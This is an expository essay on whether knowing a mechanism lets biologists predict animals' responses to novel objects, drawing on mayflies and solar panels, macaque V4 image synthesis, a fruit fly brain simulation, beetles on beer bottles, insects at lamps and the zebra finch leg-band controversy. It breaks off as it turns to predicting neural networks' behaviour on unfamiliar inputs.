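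The material under the surface also affects how strongly reflected light is polarised. Some light enters the material, scatters and comes out unpolarised, which dilutes the polarised light reflected from the surface. Black material absorbs most of that light before it gets out. A smooth black surface therefore reflects less light than a white one but polarises it much more strongly.

*Reflected polarization guides chironomid females* credits Schwind with first demonstrating, in 1991, that flying insects use reflected polarization to find water. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) applied this finding to behavior they had watched for a decade beside mountain streams in Hungary. Mayflies mated above dry roads, and the females laid their eggs there in packets of 6,000 to 9,000, which could not survive. Earlier explanations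 didn't account for this, since entomologists had supposed either that the swarms used roads as landmarks, where mayflies don't normally lay eggs, or that wet roads shone like water, and these roads were dry.

Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of plastic, foil and cloth on a road and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. On one evening in May 1996, 14 such counts of one species totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

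| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Swarming mayflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | Landed in large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 26 | 31% | Swarmed and laid eggs |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | A few landed |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | Hardly any landed |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | Hardly any landed |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | Hardly any landed |

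If the mayflies had simply been flying towards light, they would have chosen the foil and the white plastic. If darkness had attracted them, they would also have chosen the matt black cloth, which was about as dark as the black plastic. Smell probably doesn't explain their choice either, since the two plastic sheets were made of the same material. The mayflies ignored the black sheet when the researchers held it upright, so that its reflection was no longer horizontally polarised.

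The eggs on the road were observed before they were explained, so the explanation is a retrodiction in that case. The choice tests were a riskier test of it, because someone judging by resemblance would probably have expected glittering foil to pass for water more easily than dry asphalt does. The road may even be a clearer signal than the stream, because ripples make the angle and degree of polarisation vary across the water, while smooth asphalt reflects evenly.

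The response also depends on what the mayfly is doing. After swarming, the insects rested on all the test surfaces alike. A forecaster who knew only what a mayfly's eyes detect would have wrongly predicted where they rested.

*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (2015) reports a test with lamps instead of surfaces. Above the Danube, horizontally polarised light attracted on average 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as unpolarised light did.

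### From asphalt to solar panels

If asphalt attracts mayflies because it is dark and smooth, solar panels should attract them too. In 2010, Gábor Horváth, György Kriska and colleagues published experiments on panels and a remedy that follows from the same mechanism. They added white borders and grids, which hardly polarise light, and these panels attracted 10 to 26 times fewer aquatic insects than plain dark ones.

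The work can be called a forecast because the mechanism had been described 12 years before the results for panels appeared. The remedy is more impressive, because resemblance alone might have led someone to suspect a dark, shiny panel but gives little reason to expect that a few white lines would put the insects off.

Knowing the mechanism was not enough to predict how well the lines would work. Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site, reports that the grid reduces the panel's performance by about 1.8%, because the white lines cover area that would otherwise collect light. Lines that cover so little of a panel remove hardly any of its polarised reflection, so if insects responded to the total amount of polarised light, attraction should have fallen by a per cent or two. It fell at least tenfold. The insects must be sensitive to whether the polarised area is unbroken, and experimenters had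 to find out by trial how finely to break it up. Later field tests suggest that lines between 1 and 5 millimetres wide are enough.

### One matt coating and three kinds of insect

Manufacturers can also give solar panels a rough, anti-reflective coating to help them absorb more light. Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016), in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, reasoned that a coated panel should reflect less horizontally polarised light than an uncoated one, and explicitly predicted that it would attract horseflies, mayflies and non-biting midges less. To test this, they made a matt panel and a shiny one from glass and black card, laid them half a metre apart and swapped their positions every half hour.

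The prediction was right for horseflies. On 11 days at a Hungarian horse farm, the shiny panel attracted between 3.4 and 5.6 times as many horseflies as the matt one, depending on whether the observers counted flies that looped above it, touched it or landed. Beside a mountain stream, midges visited both panels about equally, and mayflies preferred the matt panel by four to one.

The evidence for the mayflies' preference is limited. The team recorded 367 sightings over eight evenings, but some may have been of the same insect returning, and the preference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). They also used only one test surface of each kind. Still, the result does not support the prediction.

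The light may explain part of the difference between the insects. Száz and colleagues treat a surface as looking like water if its reflected light is more than 15% polarised, with an angle of polarisation within 10 degrees of horizontal. In sunshine, the shiny panel met both conditions from all four directions they measured, but the matt panel met them only when the sun was straight ahead or directly behind. Under an overcast sky, both panels met them. The horsefly tests took place in warm, sunny weather, whereas the panels by the stream lay in shade, where the light is similar to that under an overcast sky.

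This gives at least two ways to use the same cue to forecast which panels insects will visit by the stream, and the mayflies matched neither forecast. If insects accept anything above a threshold, they should visit both panels equally, as the midges did. If they prefer more strongly polarised light, as earlier experiments had suggested, they should choose the shiny panel.

Száz and colleagues propose a third rule, based on how much the angle of polarisation varies. The angle varies more over rough water than over calm water, and the larvae of some mayflies can develop only in calm water. In the shade, it varied less over the matt panel than over the shiny one, so the matt panel may look calmer. The difference was small, though, with a standard deviation in green light of 6.6 to 7.7 degrees for the matt panel and 7.1 to 8.0 degrees for the shiny one. A better test would use two panels with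 the same degree of polarisation but clearly different variation in the angle.

The mayflies' response should perhaps have been less surprising. In 2014 Miklós Blahó and colleagues, including Száz and Horváth, described mayflies' attraction to matt car paint at the same stream in *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces*. As with the filtered street lamps, the information needed to correct the forecast had already been published.

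Coatings that remove more of the polarisation do attract fewer mayflies. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* (2020) describes a matt black surface with the texture of a rose petal. Smooth black plastic attracted the most mayflies (*Ephemera danica*), the petal texture under a sheet of glass attracted fewer, and the bare petal texture attracted practically none. *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces* (2020) reports that horseflies likewise ignored a matt surface but came to it when it was under glass. Insects therefore respond much as the mechanism implies when a coating nearly eliminates the cue, but if the coating only weakens it, the forecast depends on details of each species' response that nobody had measured.

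All these experiments measured attraction, which doesn't always lead to harm. None of the insects laid eggs on the panels that Száz and colleagues tested, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that polarised reflections reduce wild populations. After reaching a surface, an insect may also check other cues before it lays eggs. In the laboratory, Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) found that female midges took account of how salty the water was and whether other midges had laid eggs there (*The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*).

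### Images made for a single neuron

Neuroscientists can make more exact forecasts by predicting the response of a single nerve cell instead of a whole animal. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did so in 2019 for area V4 of the macaque brain, an intermediate stage in the processing of what the monkey sees. They designed images to make particular recording sites in V4 more active than natural images do. (Each site picks up one neuron or a few neighbouring ones.) *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) reuses recordings of this kind and describes how researchers obtained them. In outline, the method works like this:

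1. The researchers show monkeys 640 grey pictures of objects, such as faces, cars and fruit, in random positions on random backgrounds. They count the electrical pulses, or spikes, at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears, and average the counts over dozens of repetitions.
2. They feed the same pictures to AlexNet, an artificial neural network that recognises objects in photographs. For each site, they look for a weighted combination of AlexNet's internal values that reproduces the site's responses.
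3. They take an arbitrary image and calculate how the predicted response would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. They adjust every pixel a little in the direction that raises the prediction, then repeat this many times.
4. They show the finished image to the monkey and compare the measured response with the predicted one.

The third step is easier to see in symbols. Let x be the list of pixel values, f(x) AlexNet's internal values for that image and w the weights found in the second step. The predicted response is r(x) = w · f(x), and each adjustment is

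x → x + η∇r(x)

where ∇r(x) lists how much the prediction rises for a small increase in each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. The results are patterns unlike any photograph, so they are novel options for the monkey and the model alike.

Bashivan and colleagues reported that they could push activity at V4 sites beyond the levels produced by natural images, though their control was imperfect. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023), a review, says that measured responses in such experiments generally match the predicted firing rates. An exact match would be surprising, because a search for the highest prediction tends to pick images whose effect the model overestimates. An image can therefore produce more activity than any natural image and still fall well short of its predicted rate. Suppose 1,000 images would each make a neuron fire 50 times a second, and the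 model's predictions for them are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10. The highest prediction will typically be about 82, but the neuron will still fire 50 times a second when the animal sees that image.

These forecasts come from a mechanism only in a loose sense. The researchers fitted AlexNet's computation to the neurons' past responses instead of tracing the wiring from the monkey's retina to V4. Still, past responses alone are not enough to predict the response to an image unlike any of the earlier ones, so AlexNet's computation must share something with the real one to get such images right.

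Carlos Ponce and colleagues published a different method in the same year, which finds images that strongly excite a neuron without forecasting its responses. It uses a generator, an artificial network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), the generator can draw countless combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures, many resembling objects or parts of objects and others resembling no particular object. The experimenters show a batch of its pictures to a monkey and score each by how fast the chosen neuron fires. A search algorithm then combines and alters the lists behind the best pictures to make the next batch. After many rounds, the experimenters have an image that excites the neuron strongly, but they may not know why it does.

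Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested this kind of search on artificial units because the necessary comparisons would take far too long with neurons in a living brain. The search can find only images that its generator can produce, so in the experiments reported in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), neurons in three visual areas of the macaque brain guided two searches at once, each with a different generator.

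*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) compared forecasts from a model with forecasts from resemblance. The researchers started with the image that should excite a given neuron most, and used a model to find variants of it that should excite the neuron about as strongly. They also made control images by altering the original image in random directions, keeping every control closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the variants were. The controls produced only about 55% as much activity as the variants, whereas a forecast based on resemblance would have had them produce more.

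The result is less clear for individual neurons. About 37% responded significantly less to the controls, or 21% after correction for the number of tests. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a crude measure of resemblance, since shifting a striped picture slightly sideways changes most of its pixels. A forecaster who knew more about which images look alike to a mouse might have come closer to the model, but would then be using some knowledge of the mechanism.

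However, predicting a neuron's firing is very different from predicting a choice. The monkeys in these experiments only had to keep their eyes still while pictures appeared. An image that drives one V4 site to extraordinarily high activity might interest, bore or frighten the monkey, and the model of the site does not predict which.

### A fruit fly brain in a simulator

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, went all the way from the senses to movement in a much smaller brain. They started from a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, made from electron-microscope pictures, that records which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses (the contact points through which one neuron influences another). Their simulation includes about 127,400 neurons and treats them all alike. Each has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts,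 rises or falls with input from other neurons and leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Between spikes, two equations govern each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage, V_rest is its resting level and g is the input still acting on the neuron. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, so input fades faster than the voltage does. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two neurons if the upstream neuron excites its targets, and falls by the same amount if it inhibits them.

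Solving the equations for a single spike shows that the voltage rises by at most about 16% of the jump in g. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Neurons with weaker connections fire only when several spikes arrive close together, which is how the model combines signals.

Shiu and colleagues took every number from earlier measurements or from the map, except the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose that value so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthparts, so the simulated fly starts to feed when MN9 fires.

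In the model, the researchers make chosen neurons fire at random moments at a set average rate and record which others become active. They can also silence a neuron by removing all its output and see whether MN9 still responds. With the real connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100.

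### How many of the fly predictions came true

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments and found that 91% agreed. But 106 of those predictions came from one screen in which most of the answers were "no".

For the screen, they bred flies in which red light activates one type of neuron at a time in a part of the brain that controls feeding. The model predicted, for each of 106 types, whether activating it would make MN9 fire. Observers who did not know which flies they were watching recorded whether the proboscis lifted.

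| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types (95%), but answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 (87%). The 11 types for which the model predicted movement are better evidence. Ten of them lift the proboscis, compared with the one or two expected among 11 types picked at random.

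Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, or about 49 of 58 predictions. Some of these concerned experiments that members of the team had already published, which identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar, and predicted that eight of them activate MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar, and the model identified three of them. These are retrodictions, but fairly good ones, because the wiring map and most of the numbers came from elsewhere and the researchers could adjust only one number.

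Other predictions appear to have come before the experiments, although the publication presents both together. One concerned a group of taste neurons named after a receptor they carry, Ir94e. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and earlier work suggested that they help attract flies to it. The model predicted that they would instead inhibit feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. The researchers then activated the neurons with light while offering flies sugar solution. Fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak solution, but activating the neurons did not stop them from responding to one 20 times as concentrated. Activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both solutions, as the model had also predicted.

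The forecast about Ir94e depends on an assumption that the wiring map cannot confirm. The chemical messenger glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, but Shiu and colleagues assumed, based on earlier work, that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, the model no longer predicted that Ir94e or bitter-sensing neurons would suppress feeding. Changing synapse strength by 30% mattered less, and overall accuracy remained at least 85%.

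They also tried the model on a circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed it. Someone looking only at the synapse counts would have wrongly expected both groups to activate aBN1, the first only somewhat more strongly. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may cancel its direct effect.

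### Switching on a neuron and meeting a new object

Most of these successes concern what happens after a particular neuron becomes active, not how a fly will respond to something it has never encountered. To simulate the response to a new sweetener, someone would first have to find out which taste neurons it activates and how strongly. Researchers had this kind of knowledge about the mice engineered to make an opioid receptor in their sweet-sensing cells, because they knew from the receptor which drug would activate those cells. With both kinds of knowledge, one could in principle forecast a fly's first response to a new substance. Shiu and colleagues did not try this. They tested flies with sugar, water and bitter substances, which flies have always encountered, or with light that acted directly on the neurons.

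Even when the right neurons are known, a real object usually stimulates many at once, and the fly has to choose between responses. Dust, for example, covers the whole body, but a dusty fly cleans its head first and works backwards. In *Spatial Comparisons of Mechanosensory Information Govern the Grooming Sequence in Drosophila*, Zhang, Guo and Simpson (2020) used a model to predict that the head comes first because it supplies the stronger touch signal. They tested this by using two beams of light to activate touch neurons on different parts of the body, and found that the ratio between the two inputs determined where the fly began. They predicted the order of the responses, which goes further than predicting that each input alone makes a fly groom.

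More detailed wiring maps are becoming available for such questions. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) uses an electron-microscope reconstruction of the fly brain to trace how touch neurons from different parts of the head connect to the circuits that direct grooming. Such a map could help predict where a fly will aim its legs when a speck lands on an unusual spot, though it doesn't by itself show how strongly a given speck excites the neurons under it.

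Two failures of Shiu and colleagues' model probably come from other things it leaves out. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it would not. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the cells downstream to fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for normal feeding in real flies but not in the model. The researchers suspected that it communicates through neuropeptides, small proteins that can act on distant cells without a synapse. When they blocked an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, the flies behaved as though Usnea were silent.

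The model leaves out neuropeptides, circulating hormones and direct electrical connections between neurons. Its connection strengths never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn to avoid a food that once made it ill. It also cannot be hungry or thirsty, so it responds to water equally well before and after a drink. A real fly that has had enough to drink is much less likely to extend its proboscis, which is why Shiu and colleagues dried their flies out for three hours before offering them water.

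## Mismatches that surprised researchers

Horváth, Kriska and their colleagues understood how mayflies find water before they tested a solar panel. But in most of the famous mismatches, somebody first noticed an animal behaving oddly, and biologists looked for a mechanism afterwards. Whether they could have predicted the behaviour depends on what they lacked at the time. For beetles on beer bottles, they mainly lacked a reason to ask. For insects at lamps, they lacked the right explanation of a response that everyone knew. For zebra finches and coloured leg bands, the response itself probably never existed.

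### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were doing fieldwork on another subject near Dongara, Western Australia, when they found large brown male jewel beetles trying to mate with empty beer bottles at the roadside. They described the find in a two-page note, *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983).

KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes the researchers' account of a quick test. They put four of the bottles, squat brown 370-millilitre "stubbies", on open ground where flying males could see them. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. In all, six males mounted bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. On one of the bottles they had found earlier, a male kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals.

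Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are larger and cannot fly. Gwynne and Rentz proposed that the males were responding to the bottle's shiny brown colour and to a band of small bumps near its base, which reflected light much as the dimples on a female's wing covers do.

The evidence that either colour or bumps attracted the males is thin. Beer did not attract them, since the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the neck. Crew reports in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* that the beetles also ignored bottles of other shades. That suggests colour matters, but it is little evidence about the bumps. To separate the two features, the researchers would have needed to test a smooth stubby of the same brown and a bumpy one of another colour. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011),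 Gwynne said that they had "surmised" the explanation.

Gwynne and Rentz told Live Science that the brewery never answered their letter. The newer bottles lack the bumps, but Gwynne could not verify that his research was the reason. The story is often told, by KUNC for example, as if the breweries removed the bumps and the beetles then lost interest, which would have been a useful experiment. Years later, rangers in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange objects such as traffic cones and safety vests, which are neither brown nor dimpled. The males may follow a much looser rule than the one Gwynne and Rentz proposed.

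Selection history would have given a forecaster a starting point for listing bottles as a candidate beforehand. Gwynne notes that a mating mistake does a male little harm, because sperm takes little to produce. In the signal-detection model, the threshold is low when approaching the wrong object does little harm and approaching the right one brings a large benefit, so males should accept poor imitations of a female. Studies of other jewel beetles, most of them more recent than the bottle observations, fit this prediction. *Semiochemical and Communication Ecology of the Emerald Ash Borer, Agrilus planipennis* reports that males try to mate with dead beetles pinned to leaves, and that males of two related species land on other insects of about their own size and colour.

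From there, a forecaster could have listed the shiny brown things, at least as big as a female, that lie on the ground where these beetles live. The list would probably have included stubbies, because drivers in the area often threw them out of car windows, but nobody had a reason to write it. The same failure seems to explain another case that KUNC describes, in which American farmers put red insulators on electric fences and hummingbirds died when they touched the wires with their beaks. Anyone who had watched hummingbirds at red flowers could have predicted the visits, but people who choose colours for fence parts don't usually think about the birds.

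Using the list to make predictions would also have been harder than writing it. A forecaster might reasonably have predicted that some males would land on a stubby, but not that they would stay until someone pulled them off, since touch or smell could have corrected the mistake. Not all jewel beetles are fooled by imitations, either. *Enhancing Buprestidae monitoring in Europe* found that fluorescent yellow traps caught more of them but that adding decoy beetles made no difference. It suggests that a decoy works only with the right combination of cues, which may differ between species.

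### Why insects gather at lamps

People have trapped insects with lights since Roman times, so nobody was surprised when street lamps collected moths. What remained in dispute was the reason. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, list four popular theories:

- Insects fly towards a lamp as they would towards a gap in the leaves, to escape.
- They use the moon as a compass and mistake the lamp for it.
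- The lamp's heat attracts them.
- The lamp blinds them, so that they fly erratically and cannot get away.

To choose between these theories, researchers need to know how an insect moves and orients its body as it flies around a lamp at night. Until recently, cameras and tracking software were not good enough to record this. One earlier experiment attached moths to small polystyrene boats instead. Fabian and colleagues filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with two synchronised high-speed cameras, mostly at 500 frames a second, using infrared light that the insects apparently could not see. In the laboratory, they glued a frame with three reflective markers to the back of each moth or dragonfly to measure how it tilted its body.

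The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and seldom flew straight at it. Physiologists already knew from tethered insects that an insect keeps its back to the brightest part of its surroundings, a reflex called the dorsal light response. Throughout the history of insect flight, the brightest part has been the sky, even at night, so the reflex helped insects stay the right way up.

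A little mechanics shows how the tilt can trap an insect. Its wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, mainly towards its back. If it banks by an angle φ, part of the push holds it up and part pulls it sideways, towards the lamp. For an insect that flies level at speed v, the two parts balance gravity and the turn when

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The common darter, one of the dragonflies in the study, had a median bank angle of about 12 degrees under a lit ceiling and 44 degrees near a lamp. At an illustrative speed of 2 metres a second, 12 degrees gives a gentle curve with a radius of 1.9 metres, and 44 degrees gives a circle with a radius of about 0.4 metres. The insect circles the lamp without ever steering for it.

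When an insect flies over a lamp, its back turns towards the light, so its wings push it downwards and it falls. If this explanation is right, a light should bring insects down when it comes from below, but should not disturb their flight when it spreads across the space above them, as skylight does. To test this, the researchers shone an ultraviolet lamp at a white sheet that was either spread on the ground or stretched overhead.

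| Light | Recordings | With circling | With stalling | With an insect upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bulb hung facing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Bulb on a tripod facing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
| Lit sheet on the ground | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Lit sheet overhead | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

A recording can count in several columns, and the researchers judged the manoeuvres by eye. The two bulbs don't test the prediction well, because insects turned over at both. The sheets test it much better. Insects turned over in 42 of 46 recordings with the lit sheet below them and in 2 of 55 with the lit sheet above, where most of them simply flew through. If they had been trying to escape towards the light, they should have flown up to the overhead sheet. (Small insects in a tank lit from above did fly up to its ceiling, so the escape theory may be right about some situations.)

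The compass theory predicts that an insect will keep the lamp on the same side of its body. Fabian and colleagues switched off the lamp that an insect was circling and switched on another nearby. In 25 of the 37 trials in which the insect went on to circle the new lamp, it changed direction, putting the light on its other side. The heat theory doesn't easily explain why LED lamps trap insects in large numbers, since they give off hardly any infrared radiation.

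A simulated insect with the reflex performed all three manoeuvres. In 300 runs with random settings and starting positions, it typically stayed at about the same distance from the lamp. Without the reflex, it typically moved away at nearly 2 metres a second. This shows that the reflex is enough to trap an insect, though other factors may also contribute.

Some species did not behave as predicted. In 71 recorded flights, three oleander hawkmoths flew directly over upward-facing bulbs and never turned over or circled. Vinegar flies also flew normally whether the light came from above or below. Fabian and colleagues don't know why, and the hawkmoths are especially puzzling because lamps in the field do trap them. Wavelength also mattered for other flies, which crashed when ultraviolet light came from below but not when the light was white.

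The reflex should also make insects tilt towards a low moon, and the researchers cannot explain why it doesn't. They also didn't test what brings insects to a lamp from far away. In one experiment they cite, only two of 50 tracked moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight there, so lamps may mostly catch insects that happen to be passing.

Yong and colleagues used moths as an example of a new source replacing an old one, with street lamps taking the place of the moon. It now seems that, at close range, the lamp replaces the sky. Anyone could still predict from past behaviour that a new lamp would collect insects, but the mistake matters to someone designing a lamp. The compass theory gives no reason to expect that a glowing sheet will be harmless overhead but disastrous on the ground. Based on their results, Fabian and colleagues recommend fewer upward-facing and unshielded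 lamps and less reflection from the ground.

Physiologists had already described the reflex that keeps insects upright, but they lacked evidence that it, rather than navigation or escape, controlled an insect's flight near a lamp. While everyone described the behaviour as attraction, this reflex can't have seemed an obvious explanation.

### Leg bands and hidden preferences

Ornithologists put coloured plastic bands on birds' legs to tell individuals apart. In the early 1980s Nancy Burley reported that the colours changed how attractive zebra finches were to each other. Females preferred males with red bands to males with light green ones. Light blue was nearly as unattractive as green on both sexes, while black and pink made females more attractive. Burley later reported that red-banded males produced about twice as many young with their partners as green-banded males did.

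If finches care about the colour of a plastic ring, they have what biologists call a hidden or latent preference, which is a response to a feature that no ancestor displayed. Such preferences can arise because a mechanism gives some response to every input it can register, including inputs that never occurred while it evolved. Selection cannot correct a response that no animal has ever made. The two imaginary birds that ate the same ancestral berries but would treat a gardener's 25-millimetre hybrid differently have different hidden preferences. Robertson argues in *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* that entirely new signals can trigger traps in this way, without imitating any cue from the animal's past.

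The preference for red bands also had a more ordinary explanation. The Max Planck Institute for Ornithology's *In monogamous species, a compatible partner is more important* (2018) says the effect sounded plausible because male zebra finches have deep red beaks, and a red band would amplify that color. This after-the-fact explanation is suspiciously flexible, because if females had preferred green bands, someone could have said that green makes a red beak stand out.

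The effect entered textbooks, and many other researchers reported versions of it. One team found that red-banded males gained weight and courted more vigorously even after months in all-male groups, where no female could have encouraged them. Seguin and Forstmeier (2012), in *No Band Color Effects on Male Courtship Rate or Body Mass*, tried to repeat this in four experiments with 153 males from a domesticated population and a nearly wild one, and found no effect. When they combined their results with all published results, the average difference between red-banded and green-banded males was 0.02 standard deviations for courtship and −0.07 for body mass.

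These experiments did not test whether females prefer red bands. The evidence for that preference came from experiments in which a female chose between males, and at that point it was better. Wang, Forstmeier and colleagues (2018) posed the larger challenge in *Irreproducible text-book “knowledge”*. They counted 39 publications that compared red and green bands on males, of which 23 supported the effect, 8 partly supported it and 8 found no effect. Early publications were more often favourable. They then analysed eight experiments of their own with 730 banded birds, more than in all 23 supportive publications together. The birds raised 1,440 young to independence, and genetic tests identified the parents. Band colour explained none of the differences in how many young a bird produced.

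Three of the eight experiments were poorly suited to the question, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. In two, the birds had already formed pairs before they received their bands, and in the third their bands were changed after two weeks. The experiments also measured reproduction rather than choice, and females could have a slight preference for red that makes no difference to how many young the birds raise. But Burley's claim was also about reproduction, and a twofold difference should have been hard to miss.

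In *Replication Failures Highlight Biases in Ecology and Evolution Science*, Law quotes the biologist Leigh Simmons defending the original studies. Simmons accepts that the effect is not universal but thinks Burley may have found a real one under her conditions. For example, her birds' diet might have affected their colour vision, or her bands might have been made of a different plastic. SORTEE's *An iconic finding in behavioral ecology fails to reproduce* (2018) replies that nobody can disprove an undiscovered condition of this kind, so the effect's supporters should identify the condition and show that the effect comes back. That seems fair, particularly since Wang and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied between their four populations or eight experiments. They also found that published effects are closer to zero in studies with larger samples, as one would expect if small studies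 were published mainly when they found an effect.

*Colour Cues That Are Not Directly Attached to the Body of Males* shows how easily a surprising preference could enter the literature if researchers stopped after one experiment. The first of its four experiments found that coloured objects near a male zebra finch affected females' choices, but the other three did not find this effect.

People's taste for aspartame is a far better example of a hidden preference than the finches, because repeated experiments have confirmed it and researchers know which receptor is responsible. The case for hidden preferences therefore doesn't depend on the finches. Aspartame also shows that whether a preference counts as hidden depends on the level of description. Sweetness was a familiar cue to human ancestors, but aspartame was new to the receptor, and nothing in the ancestors' diet would have revealed that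 the molecule fits it.

### Sorting the surprises

To predict a response from its mechanism, someone has to think to ask about the option, describe it in terms of the mechanism's inputs, know the response to those inputs, pick the mechanism that determines the choice, and rule out anything that would override it. The table lists the main obstacle in each case and includes sweeteners and turtle lighting for comparison.

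| Case | What failed | What a forecaster lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Jewel beetles and beer bottles | Asking | A reason to think about roadside litter |
| Insects at lamps | Picking the right mechanism | Evidence that a reflex for staying upright was in control |
| Zebra finches and leg bands | Nothing that anyone can identify | A response that other researchers could reproduce |
| The first artificial sweeteners | Describing the option | A receptor against which to compare molecules |
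| Mice with sweetener and glucose for two days | Ruling out an override | Knowledge that the gut also detects sugar |
| Road lights and turtle hatchlings | Asking, then describing the option | The idea of comparing whole stretches of horizon |
| Filtered streetlights and loggerheads | Knowing the response to those inputs | Attention to how hatchlings respond to dim light |

The table makes the obstacles look more separate than they were. Nobody asked about bottles in 1980, so we can't tell whether an entomologist who did ask would have answered correctly. She might have known too little about how males respond to an object larger and shinier than any female. The lamp case could also belong under "wrong description", since people who thought of a lamp as a moon were describing it by the wrong feature.

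In several cases, other scientists had already published the missing information about the dorsal light response, hatchlings' attraction to brightness and loggerheads in dim light. But no one could have read about the sweet receptor or the gut's glucose sensors in 1879, because discovering them took years of later laboratory work.

### Why famous cases give no rate

The number of recorded surprises is a poor guide to how often biologists fail to foresee such responses. People remember a beetle on a bottle and forget the thousands of objects that beetles ignored, as any entomologist would have expected. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that biologists considered 10,000 combinations of an animal and a new object and predicted the response correctly in 95% of them. If they published one in five of the 500 surprises and one in 500 of the 9,500 expected results, the literature would contain 100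 surprises and 19 expected results. Surprises would then make up 84% of published cases, even though biologists were wrong only 5% of the time.

Zimmer reports that Bruce Robertson and two colleagues examined 445 studies of evolutionary traps and found that 86% of the severe traps were more attractive than the natural option. Researchers had to notice these traps and think them worth studying, and strongly attractive traps are easier to notice than weak ones, so the figure doesn't show how often new objects are more attractive than natural ones. As Zimmer says, a theory of traps must also explain why so many species do not fall into them.

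The bias can also favor expected results, as the finches show. Once textbooks had taught that red bands attract females, everyone expected positive results, and researchers found null results hard to publish. A count of famous surprises may therefore include some effects that aren't real.

A success rate means something only for a particular list of options, drawn up before anyone knows the answers. Anyone could raise the rate by adding easy questions, such as whether jewel beetles will mate with fence posts, so 95% isn't a natural figure for the true rate either. In the fruit fly screen, answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. An entomologist could pick 50 pieces of litter at random along the road at Dongara, write down which ones male jewel beetles would mount, and then set them all out. She would probably predict no mounting for most of them, so the real test would be her few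 other predictions.

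## Predicting a neural network's answers on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can test an artificial neural network on unfamiliar inputs in minutes, whereas an entomologist who put out 50 pieces of litter would have to wait for beetles. They can write a thousand inputs unlike anything in the training data, run them all and count the answers. They can also record every number the network computes, and train hundreds of networks that differ only in ways they choose. If knowing a mechanism helps anyone predict responses to something new, it should help here. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) both report that it does, but they differ on whether the forecaster has to know what causes the network's answers.

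### How a transformer processes a sequence

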